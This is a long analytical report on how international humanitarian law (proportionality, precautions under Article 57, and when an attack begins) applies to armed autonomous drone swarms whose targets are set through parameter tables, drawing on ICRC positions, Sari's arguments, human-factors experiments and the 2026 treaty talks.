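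The second test is meant to minimize harm, but it picks the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is not always the least harmful one. An attack with a harm of 0.5 and an advantage of 6 has a ratio of 0.083, while one with a harm of 1.0 and an advantage of 14 has a ratio of 0.071. The formula ranks the second higher, although it doubles the expected deaths. Kwik and colleagues defend some balancing here because the law does not require a commander to give up too much advantage to reduce harm, but the formula still allows a large advantage to justify extra harm.

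The third test encodes the rule that an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage must take the one that endangers civilians least. Someone has to define "similar". If advantages of 13 and 14 count as similar, the attacker must take the safer target, but otherwise this test does not favor it.

Kwik and colleagues present the system as hypothetical and do not claim that anyone could build all of it. They expect some functions, such as telling fighters from civilians, to remain very difficult, and they accept that commanders do not think of advantage and harm as quantities. Their proposal shows that software can apply the tests once it has the numbers, but it leaves open whether anyone can supply numbers good enough to use.

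### Can a commander set the number in advance?

Schmitt and Thurnher think a human commander could decide that destroying a tank justifies at most a certain number of civilian deaths and load that figure before launch. Because the military advantage of destroying a tank depends on circumstances, the figure would have to be either very conservative or adjustable. They suggest that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the fighting were too light to justify even that, the commander would not use the weapon. They argue that neither humans nor machines have to be perfect, because the law requires only reasonable judgement.

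An adjustable system could let people change the collateral limit by radio, or raise it automatically when it found many tanks together, since a concentration poses a greater threat. It could also consider whether a tank was driving towards the front or away from it. Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to robustly assess military advantage on their own any time soon, and they hold the people who program and launch the weapon fully responsible for meeting the proportionality rule.

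The ICRC doubts that anyone can assess proportionality so far ahead. The expected harm depends on who is near the target at the time of the strike, and the advantage of destroying identical objects changes as the war develops. Without knowing the target, the user cannot assess either in specific terms. The ICRC explicitly says that assessing the status of people and objects is hard to reduce entirely to a formula. That statement is not about proportionality, but proportionality also depends on context, so it is difficult to put into numbers for much the same reason.

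Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a target's value depends on context. Destroying a command post, they say, is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and a tank far from the front is worth less than one firing on friendly troops. This is hard to reconcile with a single conservative limit on civilian deaths. To be safe for every tank in the area, the limit has to suit the least important one. If that tank has broken down and its crew has left, destroying it may not justify any civilian deaths, so the limit has to be zero and becomes a refusal rule. The commander's decision whether to launch does not solve this, because it depends on the intensity of the fighting as a whole and not on the situation of each tank. A preset limit works better where the targets are few, similar and active, such as radars guiding missiles at aircraft during a single raid.

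Collateral limits are harder to apply when several strikes serve one purpose. The ICRC accepts that if loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger operation against an enemy's air defences, the user may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole operation. Without such a connection, each strike has to be justified separately. A table of target values can easily misstate this shared advantage. Suppose opening a safe route for aircraft is worth 40 points and requires destroying ten radars. If the staff add 40 to each radar's value, the swarm counts the same benefit ten times and accepts far too much collateral harm. Adding 4 to each radar's value instead avoids the double counting, but then destroying nine radars earns 36 points even if the tenth keeps the route closed.

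The ICRC wants strict limits on how many strikes an autonomous weapon may make in one operation, how long it may operate and over what area. It would allow the use of these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

### Three ways to meet the rule after launch

Sari starts from the same uncertainty about the target but concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once the actual target has been chosen, which with an autonomous weapon happens after activation. The people who planned the attack are still bound by the rule, and he sees three ways for them to comply.

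One option is to bring humans back to make the assessment. The weapon would have to send them at least some of its sensor data, and waiting for an answer would almost certainly slow the attack. A second option is to automate the assessment, as a penalty or the 2022 proposal would. But Sari reports near universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements it requires. The last option is to program the weapon to disengage whenever it detects a risk of collateral harm. This demands less of the technology but severely limits what the weapon can do, and Sari expects that avoiding all damage to civilian objects will be harder than avoiding harm to civilians.

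Jamming removes the first option just when a swarm is most likely to be working alone. A designer could combine the first and third options, so that a drone that detects civilians holds back unless a person with a working link assesses and approves the strike. A jammed swarm would then forgo some attacks that a commander would have judged lawful and worthwhile. An enemy could exploit this by placing a jammer and a few civilian cars next to anything it wanted to protect.

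## How far a commander can foresee the resulting attacks

A commander can explain any single entry in the parameter table in one sentence. Predicting the entries' combined effect is harder, and the difficulty depends on whether the commander wants to know which strikes are possible, how likely each one is, or which ones will happen.

Suppose three drones search an area with four vehicles in it. Each drone can attack one vehicle, and no two attack the same one. If all four vehicles match the target profile, the swarm could strike any one of them (4 ways), any two (6) or any three (4). That makes 14 possible sets of struck vehicles, not counting the case where it strikes none. If only two vehicles match, there are 3 possible sets.

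A commander who knows the 14 sets knows which attacks are possible. If the strikes don't affect one another, the commander can judge each of the four vehicles separately instead of judging all 14 sets. The sets matter when the effects of strikes combine, for instance when the civilian harm from several of them adds up. The number of sets also grows much faster than the number of vehicles, and with 20 matching vehicles and three drones there are 1,350 sets. In practice, a commander rarely has a list of vehicles to count. Without one, the commander can only describe the possible targets by type, such as any launcher of a certain model that enters the area in the next hour.

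To work out how likely each attack is, a commander needs to know each vehicle's chance of turning up as well as the table. Suppose the swarm works down a ranking of the four vehicles, and each vehicle independently has a 50% chance of turning up. The swarm attacks the lowest-ranked vehicle only if that vehicle turns up and at least one of the others doesn't, which has a probability of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 44%. If every vehicle's chance of turning up rises to 90%, the probability falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 24%. The lowest-ranked vehicle is then less likely to be attacked, even though it is more likely to be there and its entry in the table hasn't changed.

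A commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly which strikes it will make. Allocation software is often deterministic, so an engineer with a complete record of the sensor readings could calculate every strike, but that record exists only after the flight. To know the strikes at launch, the commander would have to choose each object to be struck, and then the weapon would no longer be selecting targets. Foresight is therefore a matter of how well the commander knows which strikes are possible and how likely each one is.

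### How small changes combine

In the earlier example with a radar worth 13 and two trucks worth 4 each, a second drone on the radar adds 3.12 and a first drone on a truck adds 3.2. An officer tests raising the radar's value to 13.2, and the allocation stays the same because the second drone now adds only 3.168. With the radar's value still at 13, an engineer tests lowering the kill probability against trucks from 0.8 to 0.79. The allocation again stays the same, because a first drone on a truck still adds 3.16. But when someone loads both changes, the second drone on the radar adds more than a first drone on a truck (3.168 compared with 3.16), so the radar gets a second drone and one truck gets none.

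Cut-offs can produce bigger surprises. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes software that sorts simulated patients during a pandemic. Patients start with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild symptoms. If beds are free, those with at least 2.5 points go to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 go to an ordinary ward, and everyone else goes home. Beforehand, the user chooses whether to favour patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. Each preference adds 0.25 points for patients who fit it and subtracts 0.25 for those who don't.

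One preference never moves a patient across a cut-off, because every starting score is half a point from the nearest one. With two preferences, patients can only cross upwards. For example, a patient with average symptoms who fits both reaches 2.5 and qualifies for intensive care. A third preference probably looks to the user just like the first two, but it can also move patients down. A severely ill patient who fits none of the three drops to 2.25 and no longer qualifies for an intensive care bed.

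A swarm's table has the same kind of cut-offs in its identification thresholds and collateral caps. It also has more entries and applies to objects that move.

### Experiments on people who set the weights

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 30 people each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed. The experiment comes fairly close to the swarm case because its planner used the consensus-based bundle algorithm, the auction in which each drone builds an ordered list of tasks. The participants were students and researchers, and only one had military experience. Each ran two 20-minute missions, one with fixed rules of engagement and one in which the rules changed every five minutes.

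A third of the participants worked with fixed weights. Another third could choose one priority at a time from a list of five: covering ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The rest could select any combination. A selected priority had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when unselected, because at 0.05 the planner could still have scheduled an attack without the operator's permission.

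Clare and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in overall mission performance. The operators who could select only one priority at a time found more targets in the first five minutes, when searching was the main task. But three of these ten operators destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. The planner scheduled such attacks only if the operator had selected that goal. The operator also had to approve every launch, but this did not prevent the mistake. The single-priority group changed the weights an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for the group that could combine goals. Clare and colleagues think the extra work probably led to the errors, though three people are too few to establish the cause.

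Operators who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, although they did no better overall. One of them still wrote of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." An operator's confidence in a set of weights is therefore weak evidence that they can predict the resulting plan.

All these operators could change the weights during the mission. In an experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues also describe, six people instead planned a mission beforehand, which is closer to loading a swarm before launch. In some versions they could weight target value, risk, missile use, distance and time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximize target value and minimize mission time, and the plans that did best on those measures came from a version in which they could not change the weights. Afterwards, participants said they had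 also considered other factors, such as risk. They may have planned badly, or planned well for goals that the scoring left out. A commander's staff would face the same ambiguity if a swarm's results looked poor.

Two studies of the triage task tested what happens when people state their preferences and then let software decide. Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed seven health professionals after they had worked with software that advised them, software that shared the patients with them, and software that decided alone based on their stated preferences. All seven were uncomfortable with software deciding alone, mainly because they could not overrule it. They also did not feel responsible for its decisions. One understood how the software reached its decisions but did not always agree with them.

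The same Dutch research group later tried the task on 21 people without medical training, in a February 2021 experiment reported in *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025). A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was lower when the software decided alone than when it advised the participants or shared the patients with them. It was not significantly different between the software deciding alone and participants working without any software.

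Beds were so scarce that nobody could follow the guidelines every time. Many participants learned to look ahead, for example by sending a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone sicker. The software could not follow such changes of plan. A swarm can have the same weakness if it uses its drones on the first acceptable targets when a commander would have held some back.

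The participants' stated preferences also showed no relation to the decisions, even when the software used those preferences. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to their questionnaire, which asked about patients in the abstract. Commanders who fill in a table of target values also answer abstract questions, although they usually know far more about their subject.

Participants did not report significantly less control when the software decided alone, although they could no longer intervene. With only 21 people, the study could have missed a real difference. But if the finding holds, commanders' own sense of control would be a poor measure of their actual control.

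*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a larger experiment, in which 72 participants worked with software in a simulated firefighting task. When the software was less autonomous, participants trusted its moral decisions more, agreed with it more often and had more meaningful control.

None of these experiments tested military commanders setting the parameters of an armed swarm. The MIT and triage studies measured performance, compliance and opinions, not foresight. A direct test would give officers a table of parameters and a map, ask them which objects the swarm would strike, and compare their answers with what the software does.

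### What simulations can predict

If people cannot work out the result in their heads, they can simulate the swarm many times on a computer and record what happens. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) did this for a battle between two swarms, an underwater search and the pursuit of scattering targets.

In one simulated battle, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers steered around the defenders, who gave chase, and the attackers destroyed all the defenders and the unit they were protecting. Clark and colleagues say the attackers' advantage is hard to predict without watching the battle. But after many runs, they fitted a fairly simple formula that converts the attackers' numbers and the two sides' weapons into an effective number of attackers. The defenders win when they have about twice that many drones.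 Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces the effective number of attackers by about a third.

The formula also has a sharp break. When the defenders' weapons have too short a range, the effective number of attackers jumps to between 10 and 100 times its previous size. The simulation has no programmed cut-off, and a weapon's effect fades smoothly with distance. Checking a parameter table for thresholds can therefore miss jumps that come from the way the drones interact.

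In the underwater search, vehicles were lost at random and took their unshared data with them. To cover 80% of the area, vehicles that could not exchange data needed an effective swarm size about ten times that of vehicles that could. A simulation in which drones can communicate may therefore poorly predict how the same swarm would behave under jamming.

For one pursuit, Clark and colleagues used planning software that minimized the total distance flown while limiting each target's chance of survival. It left five of the ten drones at base. Nobody had specified how many drones to send or which drone should chase which target, so the score and the constraints alone determined both.

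Once the runs are complete, such formulas let a planner compare options instantly. But they describe only the simulated models, which the team did not check against real drones, and the simulations left out delayed and lost messages. The results are also averages, and in the battle each one comes from five random starting arrangements. A commander can use an average to estimate roughly how many drones will get through, but not which ones. With an armed swarm, a commander could learn the likely number of destroyed radars but not whether the swarm would attack the one beside a school.

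### Is this different from artillery?

The ICRC sees emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interactions between drones and is hard to predict from the rules for any one drone, as a reason to doubt that a commander can control a complex swarm. It says that nobody can know such a swarm's performance with certainty, only as probability distributions tied to the conditions its users anticipate. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. That conclusion doesn't obviously cover a swarm that allocates targets through a fixed auction with fixed parameters, though its drones may use machine learning to recognise targets.

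Gunners work with probabilities too. Shells fired from the same gun at the same setting land in different places. If the errors in range followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 metres, about 95% of the shells would land within 100 metres of the average range, but nobody could predict where the next one would land. An objection to using weapons whose effects are known only as probabilities would therefore apply to artillery as well.

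A gunner chooses where to aim, and chance affects how far the shell misses. A slight change in the wind moves the shell only slightly, so the danger falls with distance from the aim point. With a swarm, chance also affects which object becomes the target. A slight change in an identification score can send a drone to a different village, so a truck eight kilometres from the radar may be in as much danger as one parked beside it.

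The probabilities are also harder to establish for a swarm than for artillery. An army can fire hundreds of shells on a range, measure the scatter and correct for weather and distance. A swarm's probabilities depend on traffic, decoys and the enemy's actions, and an enemy who learns what attracts the drones can change them. This is a stronger argument for the ICRC's position than emergence alone, because a commander may not know the probabilities, and a distribution based on anticipated conditions leaves out unanticipated ones.

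Tight limits make a swarm's attacks more like artillery fire in how well a commander can foresee them. If a swarm may attack only one type of launcher, in a small area, for ten minutes, and nothing else there resembles that launcher, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about which launcher the drones hit first. Artillery can also be less predictable than its scatter suggests. Gunners who fire at a map reference without an observer may not know who is there, and a wrong reference moves every shell. A swarm still involves a different kind of uncertainty because its drones, unlike shells, can pick another target. But how much a commander can foresee is a matter of degree, and with a swarm it depends heavily on the limits set before launch.

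### Previews, sensitivity tests and limits

The MIT planner let operators preview a change by dragging an unassigned task into the schedule. It then showed the new plan beside the current one and its own proposal. This worked because the vehicles had already found the objects involved. For a preview before a swarm launches, staff would have to run the software on many situations with invented objects and count the results.

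Previews can easily miss rare results. If one mission in 100 would end with a strike on a bus, 100 random previews have a 37% chance of not showing it, and 300 previews still have a 5% chance. If none of the invented situations includes a bus, even 10,000 previews won't show how the swarm would treat one. But commanders can study previews before they are under time pressure. In the triage study by van der Waa and colleagues, the software could explain its decisions during the task, but one professional said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients.

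A sensitivity test changes one entry at a time and records when the allocation switches. For the radar worth 13, it would show that an increase of less than 3% sends a second drone there and lets a truck escape. A commander who meant only "about 13" would learn that this estimate was too rough to determine whether the truck escapes. But testing entries separately would miss the change described earlier, which occurred only when the officer's and the engineer's revisions were combined. Testing ten entries one at a time, each at its current value, a higher one and a lower one, takes 21 runs. Testing every combination of these values takes 59,049. A computer could easily run them all, but no commander could read all the results, so somebody would have to decide which ones the commander sees.

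Previews and tests show a commander more of the attacks that could result, and limits reduce the number of possible attacks. In the table, 20 vehicles match the target profiles, and each of three drones can strike a different one.

| Limit | Vehicles at risk | Possible sets of struck vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the three drones | 20 | 1,350 |
| One strike in total | 20 | 20 |
| Half the area, containing 10 of the vehicles | 10 | 175 |
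| One target type, with four vehicles of that type | 4 | 14 |
| The same type in half the area, containing two of them | 2 | 3 |

Limiting the number of strikes greatly reduces the number of possible sets of targets and caps the total harm, but it leaves all 20 vehicles at risk, so someone who has to judge each possible target must still judge all 20. Limits on area and target type remove vehicles from risk, provided that the drones locate themselves correctly and the target profiles work. A civilian lorry that also matches the profile for the one approved type remains at risk.

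Limiting a mission's duration matters most where there is traffic. If six vehicles that match the target description enter the area each hour, an average of one will arrive during a ten-minute mission and twelve during a two-hour mission. A shorter mission also leaves less time for a vehicle to change hands or for civilians to gather around it, but it may end before the target radar switches on.

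The ICRC bases its call for such limits on the need to assess every possible strike in advance, and it points to older weapons treaties that contain similar limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban, but only if they hold no more than nine explosive submunitions, each built to find and attack one object and equipped with electronics that can destroy or deactivate it. A 1907 convention required certain naval contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. An equivalent rule for a swarm that loses its link would make its behaviour much easier to foresee, but would also rule out many of the missions for which armies want autonomy.

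## What the law counts as an attack and when it must be assessed

A commander can usually foresee a swarm's strikes only as types and probabilities. Whether that is enough depends on what the law requires to be assessed, and by when. Most targeting rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". When a soldier fires a rifle, the decision and the violence are a second or two apart, so it hardly matters which one starts the attack. It matters more with a swarm, because an hour can pass between the last human decision and the first explosion, and one decision can lead to a dozen explosions.

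### What Article 57 requires, and of whom

Article 57 of the same treaty lists the precautions an attacker must take. In the ICRC's summary, the attacker must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm
- do everything feasible to assess whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive
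- call off or suspend an attack, as far as is feasible, once it is clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive
- warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it
- choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one that endangers civilians least.

The United States has never ratified the treaty, but the duty to verify is also part of customary law. One draft from the 1970s said that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military. The British delegation objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference settled on feasible effort. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander who did everything feasible and still hit a civilian bus has therefore not broken the duty to verify.

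The first three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland and Austria argued at the drafting conference that this phrase could only mean the higher levels of command. Sari finds that most states now read it more broadly. The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Under the manual, anyone with any discretion over how to carry out the attack is responsible.

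By that test, the staff officer who enters the target values for a launch is a planner. An engineer at the base who lowers a match threshold for the same launch is probably one too. An engineer who set a default kill probability at the factory three years earlier is harder to classify. That number may determine which truck escapes, but when the engineer chose it, there was not yet an attack over which to exercise discretion.

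### One attack, two or three

In the radar example, two drones dive on one radar forty minutes after launch, and a third heads for another. These are three attacks if each drone's strike counts separately, and one if activating the swarm counts as the attack. If the whole operation counts as the attack, the three strikes may be only a small part of it, since it also includes manned aircraft. The ICRC counts two attacks, because it treats each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a particular object as one attack, whether with one strike or several at once.

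How many strikes count as one attack matters most for proportionality. Suppose a swarm makes ten strikes. Nine hit radars with nobody nearby, and the tenth hits a truck and is expected to kill four civilians. If the ten strikes are one attack, the four expected deaths are weighed against the military advantage of destroying the nine radars and the truck. If each strike is a separate attack, they are weighed against the advantage of destroying the truck alone. About ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have stated that the advantage must be judged from an attack as a whole and not only from its parts. The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so unrelated strikes cannot be added together.

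Counting many strikes as one attack does not excuse hitting the wrong kind of object. Every strike is an act of violence, and the ICRC insists that each one must comply with all the rules on attacks. If nine of the ten strikes hit radars and the other hits a bus that the drones mistook for a launcher, the bus is still not a military objective.

A separate dispute concerns when an attack begins. A 2021 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as Sari summarizes it, lists several points at which an attack could begin, including when someone activates the system and it starts matching sensor data against its profiles, when it identifies an object as a potential target, and when it selects the object for the use of force. SIPRI also left open how far in advance people may make the legal assessments, how long an assessment stays valid after activation, and whether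 anyone must keep it current.

| What counts as one attack | Attacks in the radar example | What choosing the parameters can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The whole operation | One, or part of one | Most of the proportionality judgement, if the combined harm and advantage are acceptable |
| Each activation | One | The same, for a single launch |
| Each object engaged, from activation | Two | All the assessments due before launch, but only if every possible strike would be lawful |
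| Each object engaged, from its selection | Two | The categories and limits, but not the checks on the particular object |

The starting point also affects the duty to cancel. If the attack begins at activation, that duty applies for all forty minutes of the flight, and news that a refugee convoy has entered the area could require the commander to cancel. If it begins when a drone selects the radar, there may be only seconds left to cancel it. Before then, the treaty would still require the commander to take constant care to spare civilians, as it does in all military operations, but that duty is much less specific.

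With some swarms, it would be hard to tell even when activation occurs. Suppose the drones need a human to confirm each target while the communications link works, but are set to continue alone if it fails. The ICRC describes activation as something a human does, and also as the point at which the system no longer needs human intervention. Here the human acts before launch, but the system stops needing intervention only later, when an enemy jams the link. The only safe course for the commander is to complete the assessment before launch, as if the link were certain to fail.

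### Why the ICRC dates the attack from activation

The ICRC gives two reasons for its starting point. First, humans must make the legal assessments, and they can only do so before activation because the weapon acts alone afterwards. Second, a 1996 protocol on landmines provides a precedent. Under it, several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine, rather than when a vehicle drives over it.

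The first reason depends on the premise that no machine may make any part of the assessment, which Sari disputes. The mine precedent does not depend on that premise, but a swarm differs from a mine in that it searches for targets instead of staying where someone put it.

If the attack begins at activation, the user must judge every strike that could follow, over the whole area and period, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. In the earlier example of three drones and 20 matching vehicles, the commander must be satisfied that striking any of the 20 would be lawful. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On that view, a commander who launches the drones in those conditions has broken the law even if they hit only troop carriers.

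This is why the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A hotel with soldiers in it, or a civilian lorry that the army has borrowed, is a military objective only while the military use lasts. If the two trucks in the running example are borrowed lorries, the ICRC's proposal would exclude them as targets whatever their value, because their legal status could change while the drones are in the air.

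The ICRC wants a complete ban on using these weapons directly against people, whose status can change within seconds. States disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France, among others, treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

The ICRC also holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues. This is compatible with the demand that users complete their assessments before activation only if someone can still call the weapon off, so the ICRC wants users to be able to supervise and deactivate it. A weapon that does not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. A jammed swarm would have to rely on those mechanisms, but the ICRC does not accept that they fulfil the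 duty of precaution by themselves.

An attacker also cannot use the excuse that the weapon was too fast, or too far out of contact, for a human to intervene. If another available weapon would have allowed a feasible precaution, the rules may require the attacker to use that weapon instead. When a swarm commander expects jamming, the precautions that a crewed aircraft or a drone on a fibre-optic cable would have allowed are therefore relevant, as well as those the swarm could take after losing contact.

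### Sari's objection

Sari thinks activation is the wrong moment for completing most of these duties. The argument concerns the duty to verify and runs as follows:

1. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", meaning particular people or objects and not a type.
2. The last of the four tasks in verification is individuation, which ties the other three (information, reliability and legal status) to the object about to be hit.
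3. When someone activates a weapon that chooses its own targets, it has not yet chosen one, so there is no particular object to individuate.
4. The duty therefore stays open until the weapon has chosen.
5. If a human completed it at that point, the human would be selecting the target, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the relevant sense.

An appeal judgment and three military manuals make it hard to argue that approving a category of target is the same as verifying a target, although none of them was written with autonomous swarms in mind. When Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appealed against his conviction, the appeals chamber in The Hague refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones in which they took place. It held that the distinction between civilian and military has to be made case by case. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting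 a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify it. The British manual tells staff to keep reviewing their lists, because an enemy headquarters may have moved out of a listed building. The ICRC also warns against classifying objects in advance, with a partial exception for those that are military by nature.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. In the full NATO process, staff can validate a radar as a target days or weeks before anyone fires, but the crew still has to match the target file to the object in front of them. Sari holds that the duty ends there, at positive identification. A commander who approves a target profile has done the earlier legal work, and the swarm then matches the profile to an object.

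### The dilemma, and a way out of it

Sari argues from this that anyone who holds that a machine may never make a legal assessment must accept that no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, because the last part of verification always falls to the machine. The alternative is to give up the principle and ask how well a particular machine makes such assessments. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the first option. The ICRC and most states do not, since they propose to regulate some of these weapons rather than ban them all.

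The first option is hard to accept because it would also make the Phalanx unlawful. The Phalanx is a gun system that protects ships by detecting, evaluating and shooting at incoming missiles without operator input. It has been in service since 1980, and more than 20 states have adopted it. If no machine may confirm that a particular object is a target, the Phalanx may not do so either. A defender of the principle could answer that a missile in flight needs almost no legal judgement, but they would then be conceding that the difficulty of the judgement matters rather than who makes it.

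The wording of the treaty gives the second option some support. William Boothby, in a 2025 article in *International Law Studies* that Sari cites, argues that Article 57 leaves open whether a person or a machine takes the precautions. This reading best fits the duty to cancel, because the treaty requires that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" without naming who must do it. It fits the duty to verify less well, because the treaty does name people there. Sari adds that the French text refers to "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", which need not be limited to natural persons. These arguments from the wording are weak, because the drafters were debating the ranks of officers and did not have software in mind.

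A better argument is that a duty placed on people does not determine which tools they may use to fulfil it. Marco Sassòli, another lawyer whom Sari cites, accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they set the parameters for the robot's attack and make sure it has the information to apply them.

Critics have pointed to the rule that, when in doubt, an attacker must presume that an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is not being used for military action. Damian Copeland argues that words like "doubt" and "recognise" presuppose a human mind. Sari answers that a weapon gives effect to the presumption if it holds back whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and that the issue is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level. This works for a radar, where a good match nearly settles the legal status, but not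 for a house. A match score of 0.99 shows only that the object is a house, and the doubt is about what people are doing inside it.

The most promising reply to the dilemma starts from the ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful. A commander can sometimes know that something is true of every member of a group without having examined each one. Suppose there is strong evidence that every radar of a certain type in a stretch of desert belongs to the enemy's air defences, and that no civilians live within ten kilometres. The commander can then judge, before activating the swarm, that whatever it strikes there will be a lawful target. This human legal judgement covers every such radar without identifying them individually, so the swarm only has to find them.

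Finding and confirming a radar is itself part of verification, as Sari could answer, but the ICRC already allows machines to carry out technical tasks, so in the desert the two sides disagree mainly about what to call the swarm's share of the work. They disagree about whether to launch when the area also contains civilians or civilian objects, such as a weather radar that the drones can nearly always tell apart from the military ones. The ICRC wants these weapons used only where there are none, so it would keep the swarm out. Sari would allow the launch if the drones can verify targets to the standard the law sets, the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm, and no feasible human check would do better.

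That last condition is stricter than it may sound. Sari holds that, other things being equal, the law requires people to be involved where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. The exception is when waiting for them would take so long that the military advantage almost disappears. An army that wanted to rely on this exception would have to show how much advantage it would lose by waiting, which is easier when the target is an incoming missile than when it is a parked truck.

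### Does ranking lawful targets count as choosing between them?

The last duty on the list, in Article 57(3), applies when an attacker can choose among several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage. Sari thinks this duty may apply when a weapon ranks several possible targets, and that people cannot fully meet it before the ranking exists.

Whether the rule applies depends on what the commander wants. If the aim is to destroy both trucks and there are enough drones, no choice arises, because hitting one is not a substitute for hitting the other. If only one drone is left and either truck would do, there is a choice, and the two attacks offer about as similar an advantage as software can calculate. The tie-breaking rules described earlier, such as a random number or the order of the targets' identifiers, would then be unlawful whenever attacking one truck would clearly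 endanger civilians more than attacking the other.

A collateral cap does not solve this. Suppose truck B is near a house, with 0.1 expected civilian deaths, and truck C is in an empty field. Both trucks are worth 4. The last drone has a kill probability of 0.81 against B and 0.80 against C, so the expected gain is 3.24 from B and 3.20 from C. A cap of 0.2 expected deaths permits both strikes, and the drone chooses B because its expected gain is about 1% higher. Most lawyers would accept that the two advantages are similar, so the rule requires striking C.

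A penalty for civilian deaths would usually produce the right answer here, since even a weight of 1 lowers B's bid to 3.14. A more direct solution is to treat all bids within a set margin as equal and take the one with the lowest expected harm. Someone would have to choose that margin before launch. The parameters can implement much of this legal rule because the rule is a comparison, but the figures for expected harm still have to come from what the drones detect when they arrive.

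### The June 2026 draft and the November conference

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems for years in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's chair keeps a draft known as the rolling text. The version of 5 June 2026, as Sari quotes it, describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.

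Under paragraph 1A, a weapon stays within the definition even if a human has determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside if the people involved in the attack, from planning to execution, determine the "specific target or group of targets" themselves. Under this draft, filling in a table of target values and profiles before launch is therefore not the same as determining the targets. However, the word "group" leaves unresolved the earlier case in which a tank formation scatters after a swarm is launched at it.

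Under paragraph 11, these weapons "must only be used" in accordance with international humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. An earlier draft had "may", and all delegations supported the change to "must". Paragraph 12 adds that human judgement and control are needed to uphold compliance, though not necessarily constant direct control. The appropriate level of control depends on factors such as the operational context and what the weapon can do. Several delegations objected that the idea is vague and does not clearly reflect existing law. Sari complains that the text does not specify which tasks a machine may take over.

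Paragraph 12A comes closest. Under it, operating such weapons within a responsible chain of command includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks this could mean either that a human need only answer for the assessment, so software can perform parts of it, or that only humans may perform it, as the ICRC believes. The chair's commentary does not resolve the ambiguity, which may be partly why states that disagree could accept the wording.

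The treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not open negotiations on binding rules, although many governments and humanitarian organizations had hoped it would. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is not settled. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries have two years to suggest regulations, which could be binding or optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. Because the group works by consensus, one state can hold up the result again. In the meantime, Articles 49 and 57 remain the law, and their interpretation is still disputed.

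### American and British policy

National policy fills some of the gap. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, which President Trump ordered it to rewrite in June 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a human to approve each strike. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if they can't, they must stop or seek further input from an operator. A jammed swarm can't contact an operator, so it would have to stop. The directive's limits on time and area therefore have much the same effect as the ones the ICRC wants, although the Pentagon leaves their size to the commander.

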